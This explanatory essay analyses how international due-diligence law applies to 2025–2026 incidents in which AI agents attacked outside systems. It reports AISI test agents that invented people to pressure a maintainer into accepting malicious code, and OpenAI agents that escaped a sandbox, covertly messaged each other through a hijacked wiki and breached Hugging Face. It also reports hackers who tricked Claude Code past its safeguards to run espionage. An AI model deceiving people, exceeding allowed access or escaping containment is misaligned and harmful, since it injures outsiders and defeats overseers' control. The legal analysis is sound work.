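Governments have practical reasons for not making a formal legal claim. The ICJ can hear a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction, and a public claim may reveal how an intelligence agency traced the attack. Imposing sanctions or expelling diplomats is quicker and usually doesn't require proof that the other state broke the law. A formal claim would also commit the government that made it because, as Schmid and Erceiş point out, states that spell out what they expect of others expose themselves to the same standard.

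## How does the law apply when AI agents attack outside systems?

In 2025 and 2026, AI agents attacked outside systems during separate tests by a British government institute and an American company, and in a spying campaign that the AI company Anthropic linked to the Chinese state. In each case, a lawyer would ask who operated the agents, whether the attack crossed a border, how serious the harm was, what the state knew beforehand, how much care it took, and what it did afterwards.

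### The British institute's test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities. In July 2026, while comparing a new cyber range with an existing one, it ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. The AI agents had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the agents had open internet access, partly so that they could download tools. AISI had also switched off the developers' filters, which normally block dangerous cyber activity, to measure everything the models could do.

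Most runs went as planned, but between 25 and 28 July, agents in 10 of the runs took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and a member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it only in an isolated environment.

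Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) puts the number of affected Mythos 5 runs at nine, which gives these rates:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |
| All models | 122 | 10 | 8% |

These rates don't predict how often agents will attack outsiders in ordinary use. The public can't use the two models in the configurations that AISI tested. AISI also misconfigured the instructions in several runs, which led the agent to conclude wrongly that it could solve the challenge only by going beyond it. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks push models towards more transgressive methods, though some agents misbehaved even with correct instructions. The runs also weren't independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions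 online that later agents found and used.

The rate in ordinary use could be far lower, but ordinary use involves far more tasks. An agent that attacked an outsider once in 100,000 tasks would still do so ten times in a million.

### How careful was AISI?

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the United Kingdom's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (Dunton 2026, *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*). AISI is therefore a state organ, and its tests are the United Kingdom's own conduct, even though private companies built the models.

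The agents almost certainly acted across a border, since they used GitHub, an American platform for sharing software. GitHub confirmed that some of their actions broke its terms of service, but such a breach does not injure the United States. AISI's summary does not name the maintainer or give the countries of the other people the agents targeted.

AISI wrote that it had not anticipated behaviour this severe. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough". This is harder to excuse because on 21 July, four days before the first of these actions, OpenAI announced that its agents had broken out of a hacking test and attacked another company. OpenAI named GPT-5.6 Sol, which AISI also used in its test, as one of the models involved. After that announcement, AISI had very little time to redesign its test, but it had enough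 time to pause it.

AISI also knew that its agents could reach the outside world. In four other incidents, described in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Claude models gained access to real systems because a testing environment was connected to the internet by mistake. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) contrasts these incidents with AISI's test, where the access was deliberate. An operator that deliberately opens a connection can first consider what an agent might do with it.

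AISI has openly acknowledged its errors. It had no dedicated live monitoring of the runs, so its security team noticed the problem only through general monitoring, about three days after the behaviour began. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because this seemed unnecessary for models trained to behave well. AISI added in its August account that it already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations, so it would have trouble arguing that they were impractical here.

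AISI's response was much better. It ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert on 28 July. It then worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind, contacted other affected parties and published its account on 4 August. It also scanned about 40,000 transcripts of past tests for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. AISI found no real-world harm from the incident.

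If the duty of due diligence covers tests like this one, AISI probably failed to take reasonable care before the alert. It had complete control over the agents and plenty of expertise, and it could easily have limited their access to the sites they needed for their tools. The value of the research counts in AISI's favour, but it does not justify leaving the agents unmonitored.

In an October follow-up on the incident, AISI (2026) reported better security and monitoring and investigated why the model had behaved as it did. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation. In its written reasoning, Mythos 5 often treated the people it was targeting as part of the simulation, without a valid reason. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. The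 researchers found similar results in models from other developers.

A state's knowledge depends on what its officials knew or should have known, not on what a model "believes". But the October findings make future harm more foreseeable. An institute that runs a similar test in 2027 can't assume that a model will avoid harming people once it has evidence that they are real.

In August AISI also planned an independent review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, but its scope was not yet settled. The October assessments are useful evidence of how Mythos 5 behaves, but they are not an independent check on whether AISI took reasonable care, because they come from the test's operator and the model's developer.

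### What follows when the attack fails?

Another state would have little to claim over AISI's test, because no state appears to have been injured. A state breaches a duty to prevent harm only when the harm occurs, and the maintainer prevented it by refusing the code. AISI wrote that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow" and depended on human vigilance. If the maintainer had accepted the code and it had disabled computers in three countries, the United Kingdom might have owed compensation, even though AISI would have been no more careless.

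A state can breach a duty to assess risks even without causing harm, as Costa Rica did with its border road. AISI had evidently weighed the risk of internet access for earlier models, but a foreign government could argue that more capable models required a new assessment. That government would first have to show that the duty covers software, and even then it could probably expect only a declaration that the United Kingdom had acted wrongfully.

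The direct prohibitions are also hard to apply here. The agents apparently caused no damage or loss of function that could violate another state's sovereignty, and nobody at AISI intended to coerce a foreign government.

The United Kingdom's legal views would make a claim difficult even if the attack had succeeded. The UK regards the duty to control harmful cyber activity from its territory as voluntary, and it denies that sovereignty is a separate rule that a cyber operation can break. The bans on intervention and the use of force still apply, but an accidental software failure would rarely breach either. On the British view, AISI's agents could perhaps have disabled thousands of foreign computers without the UK breaking international law. The main uncertainty is whether the general no-harm rule covers computer networks, which the British statement of 2021 did not address.

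A government's opinion doesn't settle what customary law requires. An injured state could reply that the general duty is much older than the British objection, and that Britain relied on a related duty when it sued Albania. It could add that norm 13(c) is largely irrelevant, because AISI was running the agents itself rather than letting others misuse British territory. Britain's denial of a sovereignty rule therefore matters more in this case than the word "voluntary".

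AISI did much of what a state should do under the norm when it discovers an attack. It investigated, stopped the activity and told those affected. AISI gives practical reasons for these steps and does not mention a legal duty, so the episode is weak evidence of *opinio juris*. AISI also does not mention warning foreign governments. The 2001 Articles would require a warning in an emergency that threatened significant harm, but AISI had already stopped the agents and found no such harm.

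### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with safeguards reduced and no intended access to the internet. The agents got onto the internet anyway and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, to look for solutions to their test. OpenAI found that the agents ran commands on 41 of the platform's production workers, which process data for its users, and downloaded four private code repositories. An internal research model did most of this, with some involvement by GPT-5.6 Sol.

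Due diligence protects other states, so it matters where the victims were. The Stack describes Hugging Face as headquartered in New York, and the law firm HSF Kramer also places it in the United States. OpenAI is based in San Francisco. In the main incident, therefore, an American company's agents attacked another American company, which is a matter for American law unless the attack also affected another country.

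The attack may have crossed a border. The agents took passwords from Hugging Face worker machines in four cloud regions, which are groups of data centres and can be in different countries. OpenAI's technical report does not name the regions, give the nationality of the users whose exposed login details the agents used, or identify one of the other services involved. If one region was in Ireland, for example, the agents entered machines on Irish territory. Ireland would still have to show that entering machines that belonged to or served a foreign company violated Ireland's rights or caused it significant harm.

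An earlier incident seems to have crossed a border more clearly. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki and used it to pass messages to each other, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. If the site's server or owner was in Germany, this was a cross-border intrusion. But it would be hard to claim significant harm, because nobody was using the wiki.

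The harm to Hugging Face was mainly a loss of confidentiality and the cost of cleaning up, with no loss of customer data. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported access to a limited set of internal data and no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets. Its fuller report of 27 July, summarised in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, confirmed that the agents had read five datasets containing solutions to hacking tests.

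Copying data without disrupting anything is close to espionage, which has the weakest support of any kind of harm as a trigger for due diligence. The agents could have done much more harm because they had gained the ability to change some of Hugging Face's code, and a harmful change to files that users download could have reached many countries. Investigators found that no such change had reached the public.

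### What could the United States have known?

OpenAI had far more warning than AISI but, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), failed to act on several of the signs. In late May an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, two weeks before agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's systems, a security tool raised an alert. Staff investigated it but advised that the test could continue. After a more serious compromise in early July, OpenAI took the affected service offline and rebuilt it. It resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet the next day.

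These dates would be very damaging in a negligence case against OpenAI, but they are much weaker evidence against the United States. OpenAI is an independent company, and no published account shows that the government directed the test or knew about the warnings. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement, but did not yet know who was behind it. It announced the intrusion on 16 July, three days after the attack ended.

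A claim under the Corfu Channel rule would therefore probably fail for lack of knowledge, even if the intrusion had violated another state's rights. The no-harm rule would be more promising, because it can require a government to regulate a dangerous activity before harm occurs. An injured state would argue that American law let OpenAI run hacking agents without effective monitoring. The United States could not defend itself by blaming California for failing to regulate technology companies, because Article 4 of the Articles on State Responsibility treats the organs of a federal state's regions as the state's own.

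OpenAI's later findings suggest what a regulator could have required. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI concluded that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. At the time, it monitored many training runs this way, but not these tests. It now requires such monitoring for all training and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. When an alert is of the highest severity, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

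These rules show that better precautions were technically possible. But even the company running the tests had not applied them there, so the rules don't show that a government should have thought of them before July.

METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, published a separate review of the incident. OpenAI asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period includes the attack but not the warnings of May and June, which matter most in deciding whether anyone was careless. Outsiders still depend largely on OpenAI's own account of those warnings.

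The United States may accept a narrower duty to act once another state notifies it of harmful activity. Even that duty doesn't help an injured state here, because no foreign government is known to have warned the US government during the attack.

The American government will find the next accident harder to excuse because it now knows that agents can escape from a company's test and attack outsiders. Its export-control order against Anthropic also showed that it can restrict a company's models quickly. Costa Rica, for example, thinks the no-harm rule covers software. If the United States leaves these tests unregulated and another company's agents shut down Costa Rican hospitals, Costa Rica could argue that the United States knew of this specific risk and had the means to reduce it.

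### The campaign that Anthropic linked to China

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its programming tool, Claude Code, for espionage. According to the Lieber Institute, the targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. People chose the targets and tricked Claude into bypassing its restrictions. Claude then broke into systems, took data and sorted it by intelligence value, with very little human supervision.

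Unlike the agents in the two tests, these agents did what their operators wanted, so the people who ordered the attack could foresee it. The remaining questions are who those people were and which other states had a duty to stop them.

#### China

The term "state-sponsored," which is not a legal category, could describe military officers or a contractor following instructions, whose conduct would legally be China's own. It could also describe hackers who receive money but choose their own targets, in which case China might owe only a duty to stop them.

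Anthropic's statement is evidence of China's involvement, but it is a private company's conclusion and does not bind any government. An injured state would have to make its own case, with evidence that a court could examine.

Even attributing the attack to China might not be enough, because the legal status of espionage is unsettled. If Chinese officers copied files and damaged nothing, an injured state would struggle to identify the rule they broke. A claim under the Corfu Channel rule that China knowingly let private hackers operate from its territory would face the same problem. A claim about stolen trade secrets would stand a better chance, but sorting the data by intelligence value suggests ordinary spying.

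An injured state could also cite China's own 2021 paper on sovereignty. Read literally, the paper's reference to a state's "interests" covers espionage more easily than the Corfu Channel rule does.

#### The developer's state

The United States had some control as Anthropic's home state, because Claude Code depends on models that Anthropic hosts. But the power to close an account belongs to Anthropic, so a claim against the United States would depend on what officials knew or should have known about the misuse, or on a failure to regulate a foreseeable risk.

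Some misuse was foreseeable by then. The Lieber Institute also describes a North Korean group that allegedly used ChatGPT to make fake South Korean identity cards, which helped the group deceive researchers and journalists. But the AI produced images and people did the rest, so the case gave limited warning that a commercial tool would soon carry out most of an intrusion.

The Articles on Prevention fit poorly here because they concern accidents more than deliberate attacks by outsiders. Anthropic's restrictions also carry some weight against a claim that the United States breached its duty. An injured state would have to show that American law should have required better restrictions and that these would probably have stopped the campaign. Showing only that the hackers got around the existing ones would not be enough.

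#### States whose servers the group used

The Lieber Institute's account does not identify the countries through which the group worked. Each of those countries could owe its own duty of due diligence, but one where the hackers rented a server would have had a far better chance to notice than one whose cables only carried the data. The country that hosted Anthropic's models is a third case, because its servers produced the agent's instructions but may never have contacted a victim directly.

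Experts at a workshop that the Lieber Institute describes thought AI would make intrusions more frequent and harder to detect. This probably reduces how much an ordinary state hosting the servers used in an attack should have known about it, and makes a precise warning from the victim more valuable.

The workshop participants disagreed about whether this technology needs new law. Some saw a difference in degree and thought the existing rules were generally sufficient. Others warned that the number of attacks could soon exceed what states can handle. They were mostly discussing armed conflict, but both points apply to due diligence. The legal questions in this case would be almost the same if fifty human hackers had done Claude's work. But a state that can investigate ten incidents a week would be unable to investigate a thousand.

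### What evidence would change the answers?

| State | Would strengthen a claim against it | Would weaken a claim against it |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom (AISI's test) | Proof that the agents seriously harmed systems abroad, or that officials discussed OpenAI's incident and kept the test running unchanged | A risk assessment from before the test that considered attacks on outsiders and justified the open connection |
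| United States (Hugging Face) | Serious harm to foreign systems or users, and proof that officials knew of the earlier escapes | Proof that every affected machine and person was in the United States |
| China (espionage campaign) | Official instructions to the group, together with damage to systems or theft for commercial advantage | Proof that the group worked from another country without official help |
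| United States (as Anthropic's home state) | Proof that officials knew about the accounts and let the campaign continue | Prompt action by officials or Anthropic once they learned of it |
| A state whose servers the group used | A precise warning that the authorities ignored | Proof that data only passed through its networks |

Much of this evidence is in government files or company logs. In AISI's case, the most useful document may be a routine one, such as the approval form for the internet connection.

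### Did any government invoke due diligence?

In the published accounts of these cases, no government accuses another of breaching a duty of due diligence. A government may have complained privately, or could still make a claim later. So far, the public response has mostly concerned the companies.

By 31 July 2026 the European Commission was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about the hacking incidents, according to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. OpenAI later sent the Commission a report on the German wiki. The Next Web connects that report with the AI Act's duty to report serious incidents. A regulator can use such a law to question a company directly, without proving what the United States knew.

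The Record reports that the incidents raised questions about liability and containment across the industry. It is harder to raise those questions between governments. Hugging Face can seek compensation from OpenAI in an American court without involving any foreign ministry, and the software maintainer who rejected AISI's agent suffered no obvious loss for which a government could bring a claim.

The states that might face a claim are the ones that have least clearly accepted the duty of due diligence. A government that wanted to test the law on AI agents would therefore first have to argue that the duty binds the other state.
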